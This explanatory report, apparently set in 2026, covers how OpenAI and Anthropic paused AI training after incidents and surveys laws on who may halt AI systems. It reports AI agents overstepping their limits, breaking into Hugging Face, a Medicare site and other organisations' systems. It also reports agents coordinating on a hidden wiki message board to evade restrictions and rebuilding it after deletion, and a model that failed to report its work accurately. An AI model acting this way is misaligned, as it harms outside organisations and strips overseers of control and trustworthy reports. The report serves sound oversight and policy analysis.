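On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its instructions and permissions, or in telling users what work it had done, CBS News reported. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been extremely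 persistent, and most of the tasks they discussed on their message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The New York Times attributed the decision to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. If that is right, this is the year's clearest case of staff warnings about a model leading the company to call a halt. But the decision came after two pauses and a public scandal, so it is weak evidence that the same researchers would have succeeded in the spring.

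| Halt in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face incident and evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI had confirmed the correction and tested further | Not disclosed |
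| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions or report its work | Public release | No end date | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Not named |

Employees told the Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. Their account does not establish that Stuckey or Brockman ordered a pause. OpenAI has written that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its board reviewed the response to the Hugging Face incident, but it has not written that either body recommended a halt.

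The missing names make the halts hard to learn from. Outsiders cannot tell whether a security chief at OpenAI can pause training alone or several executives must agree. An employee who sees a danger at night would have to reach one person in the first case and convince all the executives in the second.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic responded similarly, and that both brought in METR for an outside review.

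After learning of OpenAI's breaches, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. This was a good use of another company's accident, but it also showed that Anthropic's monitoring had missed the break-ins when they happened and so had been no better than OpenAI's at detecting them.

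The companies' new safeguards differ in whether software or people act first. Anthropic's software blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person. Under OpenAI's August rule, people receive the alert first and have half an hour to assess it, although the company was also working on automatic shutdowns. Blocking first is better suited to agents that can steal credentials in three minutes. It will also end more harmless tasks, but Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms because ending a single test causes little disruption. Interrupting a long training run is much more disruptive, so there is a stronger case for letting people check the alert first.

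Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step but objected to "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The objection applies to both companies, because each chose when to pause and for how long, and neither was following a published rule about what to do after a model attacks an outsider.

### A letter and two resignations

After the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

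Some signatories could have slowed their own companies on their own, but they wanted a mechanism that would also bind their rivals. Agreeing privately on a pause could bring legal trouble, and TechSpot reports that Amodei and Altman's public support for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The employees had appealed to the government, but in September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

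Nolan writes that some people in the industry attributed the two companies' pauses to the letter. But both companies had just discovered that their models had broken into outside systems, which would have been enough reason to pause. The letter more clearly showed that concern about speed extended well beyond safety teams, up to chief executives.

In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon trained models rather than assessing their safety. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

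People who resign over safety give up a well-paid job, so their warnings are more credible than an anonymous complaint. They also lose their access to evidence and the chance to object to the next release. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing its alignment methods, stayed in the job and said publicly that the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An employee who can say this and stay is more useful than one who has to leave first, if executives have to respond to the warning.

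### Outsiders who learned late

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in. In June an OpenAI agent had also bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechSpot reports that OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September, and that it said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) quotes the prime minister as calling the incident "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor.

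A gap of about three months between the breach and the notice could mean that OpenAI had not detected what its agent did, or that it knew and delayed. Better monitoring would address the first problem, and a deadline for giving notice would address the second. Companies should also publish the date on which they discovered an incident, because the dates of the breach and the notice alone do not show which problem occurred.

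OpenAI knew about another incident before the public did. Starting in May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German website for programmers, and used it to exchange advice on completing tasks and evading restrictions. A moderator began deleting their pages in June, and the agents made backups. Two outside researchers found the activity in late August. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged employees from investigating. After the story broke, the company acknowledged that its agents had used the site (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*).

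The moderator could delete pages but could not switch off the agents. Someone in that position needs a prompt notice more than a complete one. OpenAI could have told the moderator that its agents might be responsible, that it was investigating, and whom to contact. If OpenAI had turned out to be wrong, the website would have lost a few hours to checking.

In late September OpenAI also warned several US agencies about incidents from the summer. In one, AI agents had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of any effect.

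In August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. A subpoena can establish who knew what, but usually long after a halt would have been useful.

### Assessors inside the companies

That summer, three outside evaluators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

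In six days, outside evaluators may be able to reconstruct one incident but not notice the next one developing. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them permanent access similar to an employee's, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given six METR staff such access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

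In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither company said its assessors could halt a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that outsiders at most AI laboratories could ask, warn or publish, but "cannot stop anything". The comparison with bank examiners therefore overstates the assessors' power. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to end a dangerous practice, whereas METR's strongest sanction is a critical report. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as a voluntary agreement, and that laws later made it binding.

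Outside assessors with access to OpenAI could have made a difference in July even without the power to halt tests. The security leaders who restarted the tests did not know about the agents' message board, but some of their colleagues did. An assessor who had spoken to both groups could have told the leaders the same day. Publishing findings is too slow, especially if the company asks for a delay, so assessors also need a way to directly contact whoever can stop a run.

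METR now works inside both companies and helped review the incidents at each. It can compare the companies in a way that no employee can, but if it misses a kind of danger at one, it may miss it at the other too. OpenAI's use of four assessors reduces that risk if they examine different evidence. Transluce is a useful choice because it had detected suspicious activity from outside, where it could publish without OpenAI's permission. It can see more as an embedded assessor, but OpenAI can now ask it to delay publishing what it finds.

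A modest next step would be to give these assessors the stop-work authority that offshore workers have, limited to a single training run or test. Anthropic and OpenAI could then publish how often the assessors used it and how long each stop lasted.

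## What has stopped harmful AI systems, and who may lawfully order a halt

Most harmful AI systems are never stopped. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm, and in 972 of them (80%) nothing stopped the system. When a harmful system does stop, it is most often because a company decided to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to pause training in 2026.

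### How two AI models sorted the incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a nonprofit has kept since 2020. Perez took the May 2026 version, set aside 80 incidents for developing the method, and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on the other 1,400. Neither model saw the other's answers. Each judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

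The models agreed 91% of the time on whether AI was central, 80% on what had stopped the system, and 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Because most incidents had no stop, the models would often agree on what had stopped the system by chance. Two coders who marked 80% of cases "no stop" at random would both choose that label 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for whether a stop was feasible.

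When the models disagreed, Perez personally decided the cases involving physical harm or highly autonomous systems, and settled most others by rules fixed in advance. Any case still in doubt was coded against the study's argument that harmful AI is seldom stopped. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so the two models can make the same mistake. The main result holds without the disputed cases, though. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop.

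### What stopped the other 241

Companies stopped 76 of the 241 systems, government agencies 58, courts 41, infrastructure providers (such as platforms and cloud companies) 34, and built-in cut-offs the remaining 32. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages. California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.

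Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is over, and this rule is hard to apply consistently. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, but does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. In both cases a company withdrew its machines after an accident, so a looser definition would give a figure below 80%.

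The database may miss incidents in which a cut-off prevented any harm, because there is little to report, so the small number of automatic stops does not show that cut-offs work badly. If cut-offs had prevented another 1,000 unrecorded incidents, the share of systems stopped would be 1,241 out of 2,213, or 56% instead of 20%, and cut-offs would account for most of the stops. Nobody knows the real number. The database also over-represents recent and visible harms, such as deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people).

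### Missing powers and missing switches

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In another 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require their use. In the remaining 126, engineers would first have had to build a way to stop the system.

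It can be hard to tell whether nobody had the power to stop a system or somebody had it and didn't use it. Perez's main example of a missing power is COMPAS, software that some American judges use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. Yet Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge in 2016 and let judges keep using the software, with warnings, so one could equally say that a court had the power to stop COMPAS and chose not to. The two models classified 273 of the 972 cases differently on this point.

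Many of the operators could presumably have switched off their own systems, but no one had the power to make them do it. This is also a different problem from unclear authority. The study counts halts but not the warnings that came before them, so it cannot show how often someone recommended a halt and was refused, or how long the decision took.

One coding rule raises the legal share. Perez had the models treat harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, because platforms mainly lacked a duty to take the material down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. But Perez acknowledges that platforms cannot reliably screen out such material before it spreads, so the gap could also be called technical. Reclassifying all 249 cases as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%, and excluding them would lower it to 67%.

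Lawmakers have started to fill this gap. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, American platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Union has, since 2 December 2026, banned AI systems that are designed to make such images of identifiable people without their consent, or that can readily do so and lack adequate safeguards.

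The pattern is reversed for AI agents. Legal authority was missing in only 14% of the cases involving agentic systems, a category that in this study includes driverless cars and robots. In the rest, nobody had built a way to stop the system in time. The study had only 35 agentic cases, however, and of the 30 that lacked a technical means of stopping the system, half involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The result is therefore better evidence about driverless cars than about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

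In the study, 32% of the agentic systems were stopped, compared with 18% of systems that only return an output. This may be because driverless cars already need permits that a regulator can suspend, but Perez did not test that explanation. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a San Francisco police officer in 2022. The data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents rebuilt the message board that the company had wiped.

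### Who may order a halt in December 2026

Perez also surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies, and found binding rules on stopping AI systems in only seven. The table shows the most important laws, including two American ones without such rules. A "provider" is the company that supplies an AI system, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it. A dash means Perez lists no such duty among the law's provisions on halting.

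| Law | Who may order a halt | Who must stop unasked | Who must be notified, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: AI systems (articles 26, 73 and 79) | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Deployers with reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The authority, within 15 days of a serious incident, 10 days after a death, or 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
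| EU AI Act: general-purpose models (articles 55 and 93) | The European Commission | – | The AI Office, without undue delay |
| Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent death or injury | – | – |
| Korea: Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after an investigation finds a violation | – | – |
| Vietnam: Law on AI | The responsible state agency, when necessary | Developers and providers, after a serious incident, if they cannot otherwise correct the fault | The authority, at the same time as the company acts |
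| China: generative AI (2023) | Regulators, if a provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious | Providers that discover illegal content must stop producing and spreading it | Regulators, with no fixed deadline |
| China: human-like AI services (2026) | Regulators, on similar grounds | Providers that discover a major security threat must limit or stop the service | – |
| California: SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | The state's emergency office, within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
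| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nobody | Nobody | The state's financial services department, within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule |

### Europe's powers and their start dates

The European Union has the most detailed rules, but some of the most important do not yet apply. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex and in effect since 27 July 2026, postpones the duties for high-risk systems, including the deployer's duty to suspend a dangerous system. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

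Suppose in early 2028 a city starts using a new AI system to rank emergency calls. The system puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue, and the caller dies. The city must immediately tell the provider and then the authority, and must suspend the system if it has reason to think normal use is dangerous. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act gives the provider at most ten days from learning of the death to report it. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of that report, and may give the provider up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system. If the provider does neither, the authority must restrict or withdraw the system itself.

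If everyone took the maximum time, that would be about 38 days after the provider learned of the death, or longer if the authority needed more time to evaluate the system. Meanwhile, other cities could keep using the system unless they too had reason to suspect a danger. The authority can act much faster, and should in an urgent case, but the deadlines suit an investigation better than an emergency. Oddly, a provider has ten days to report a death but only two to report serious disruption of a power grid.

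The reporting rule has formally applied since August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed. Article 79 also has limited use for now, because it covers systems that break the rules, and many of those rules are not yet in force.

The European Commission can already use its powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93 it may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, but a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may hold another formal dialogue before requesting measures. If the company offers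 to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the company's promises binding and close the matter.

The Article 93 procedure is almost the opposite of the US directive of June 2026, which took two models offline within hours. It gives the company a chance to answer, but it could be too slow for a model that is already helping criminals break into hospitals. Article 93 also concerns a model's availability on the market, so it probably would not have let the Commission stop OpenAI's internal hacking test in July.

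In the EU, a scientific panel of independent experts comes close to being an official recommender. It can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert may lead to an evaluation, but the panel cannot demand access to the model or force the Commission to act. The panel also depends on what companies disclose. Companies with the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, and the Commission has published a template for these reports.

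Since July the AI Office has also had sole authority over most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. A national regulator that suspects such a system of breaking the rules can ask the Office to investigate, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Putting one body in charge avoids the contradictory advice of 1979, but a regulator with an urgent warning needs an answer in less than four months.

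### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the broadest emergency power. Under a 2020 law, the head of any central government agency may tell a company to shut down an AI service to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must obey unless it has good cause not to. Unlike most of the rules in the table, this one does not depend on the company admitting a danger. But dozens of officials hold this power and none has to prepare to use it, so in an emergency each might wait for another to act.

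Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national allocation of these duties. After a serious incident, the company must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, which can also order a suspension. The main weakness is that these duties and powers generally apply only after a serious incident. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authority can order a halt based on the risk of serious harm alone, but only during a transition period of 12 to 18 months. It would make sense to make that power permanent and extend it to new systems.

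China designed its rules mainly to control information. A company must act quickly if its model produces illegal content, and regulators can suspend the whole service if the company refuses. Since July 2026, providers of human-like services such as companion chatbots must also limit or stop the service if they discover a major security threat, and must keep the records. Perez found hardly any other rule on what a company must preserve during a halt, though investigators will usually need those records to find the cause.

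### American regulators borrow other powers

Neither California nor New York lets officials halt a model after receiving a report. Both states require companies to report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only if it fit that description. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was designed to provoke deception of OpenAI itself.

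California normally allows 15 days for a report, while a reactor operator has 15 minutes to notify officials. The two deadlines are not fully comparable, because the nuclear notice starts an evacuation, while the Californian report mostly informs the state about something that has already happened. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is closer in purpose to the nuclear notice. But neither state requires the agency that receives a report to act on it, or ensures that the agency has experts who could. Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and publish only annual summaries, so other companies may not learn of a new danger in time.

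Only one American AI law in Perez's survey includes a binding requirement to halt, and it concerns the labelling of AI-generated output. Since August 2026, a Californian provider has had to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The law does not require the provider to revoke the licence if the customer makes the system dangerous in some other way.

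Officials who want to stop an AI system in the United States use powers written for other purposes. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. It also obtained a court order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. These powers work best when the danger resembles one the regulator already knows. They also depend on companies obeying, and a company can copy a model's weights before deleting them. In both FTC cases, the main proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement.

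Judges can cancel an official halt as well as order one. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this had not violated the judge's decision. An AI regulator that halted every model of a certain size after one accident could expect a similar challenge, and would have a stronger defense if it had tested the other models.

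### An agent may need stopping in several places

Suppose a company's AI agent starts placing thousands of mistaken orders with suppliers. Switching off the model prevents new instructions, but the program that carries them out may still be working through a queue. If the program loses access to one supplier, it may try another. If its server is shut down, the program may start again elsewhere, and the orders already placed will still arrive.

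Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the connections to other services, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms often control them. None of the 40 instruments in the survey covers the servers, processors or power supply, or provides for halting an agent in several places at once. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that term.

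The definition of a halt matters because an AI system that balances a power grid or schedules hospital staff may do more harm if someone simply switches it off. A shutdown contributed to a railway accident in Quebec in July 2013. An engineer had parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and power, as the railway's instructions directed. This was a reasonable way to treat a burning locomotive, but with no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

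Perez proposes that companies sharing control of an agent agree on a shutdown plan before they deploy it. The law could also delay irreversible actions, for example by holding a large payment for an hour before it becomes final. That would give a slow decision-maker more time, which may be easier than making the decision faster.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the White House accord

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after a defined kind of incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would answer within five days, and a federal appeals court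 could then review the order. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill that year, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Lieu's website. The bill had not become law by October.

The bill would specify who can order a halt in the United States and provide for a quick review, neither of which existed in June. But it would probably not have authorised the June halt, because Amazon had reported a weakness in Anthropic's model that no known attack had used. An official would have to wait for harm to occur before ordering a halt, which is a poor rule for the most dangerous models. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

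A legal duty to maintain a working shutdown might have helped more with OpenAI's incident in July, if the break-in had met the bill's definition. OpenAI needed until 29 July to find and shut down the last version of the models responsible. A company can't switch off a copy it has lost track of, even if ordered to, but the duty would have given OpenAI a reason to keep track.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord contains nothing about who may halt a model, but an auditor and a board committee would give worried employees two more places to take a warning.

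Voluntary arrangements can work while everyone's interests align. In 2008 security firms, internet registries and others worked together against Conficker, a worm that was infecting computers around the world. A participant later said that the group could not force members to do anything they didn't want to do, "because they'd quit". An AI company facing an expensive halt could likewise quit the accord. The accord itself suggests that some of its steps might later become law.

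### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company start by publishing who can stop a model, when that arrangement took effect, and figures such as how many decisions staff had challenged. It would also report whether anyone had used the stop or tested it in front of an independent observer. A single company could do this within a week. They call an untested authority to stop "a claim, not a fact". A contract could later give an outsider the power to halt, and a law could make the arrangement permanent.

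The case for testing is strong. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026 when an agent reached the internet. A drill might have revealed the fault and the confusion over whether someone should stop the run by hand. Staff who know a test is coming will answer their phones, so unannounced tests at night would be more informative, and they would cost little on a small training run.

Naming the person who decides carries more risk. Executives who expect the blame for any accident may refuse sensible releases, or the company may name someone too junior to refuse anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise both problems, so they want the named person to be senior and any later review to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence, not how it turned out. They would keep the names of those who objected confidential but publish the name of anyone who overrode a serious warning.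 That seems fair if whoever overrode the warning can also publish their reasons. Otherwise, an executive who correctly rejects a false alarm may look worse than one who approves every halt and never has to explain the benefits lost.

### An hour's pause that anyone can start

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed a more detailed procedure for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Any technical employee who suspected extreme and imminent danger could contact a designated colleague, who would immediately pause the training run. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid contact with the model during their turns, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

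The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause in writing to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, they would refer it to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Only the board could make the final decision on whether to resume, and the technical team would first have to present evidence that resuming was safe.

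The short time limit makes it practical to let everyone call a pause. Suppose a project has 1,000 technical staff, each of whom calls one needless pause every two years. If each pause stops the same training run for an hour, the project loses 500 hours a year, or about 6% of its time. If each lasted a day, they would total 500 days a year, and the run would never finish. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers sabotage by an employee who only pretends to be worried. Requiring senior approval after an hour limits the damage, though a determined saboteur could call one pause after another. To prevent this, the project could review anyone who calls several unfounded pauses, as long as it doesn't punish honest mistakes.

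On 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI let the hacking test continue. Under this procedure, a colleague who disagreed could have stopped the test for an hour. More importantly, extending the pause would have meant telling senior leaders about the agents' message board before the restart in July. But the procedure relies on someone being alarmed enough to use it, so it would have done little in May, when the people who saw the first signs did not understand them.

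The pause policy also needs to cover what happens if the hour runs out and no senior person has answered. If the run restarts automatically, a manager can end any pause by ignoring the phone, and at night that may happen by accident. It would be safer to keep the run paused until someone with authority has read the employee's reasons and replied. The people who control how quickly they answer would then bear the consequences of a late reply. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in 1959 the US government set up a special system for urgent intelligence, which within a year cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

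For employees who still disagree with the reply, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, where an employee who objects to a technical decision can have a panel of three review it. The panel should include experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal the panel's decision. An AI company could adopt this process without waiting for a new law, and could let a representative present the case to keep the employee anonymous.
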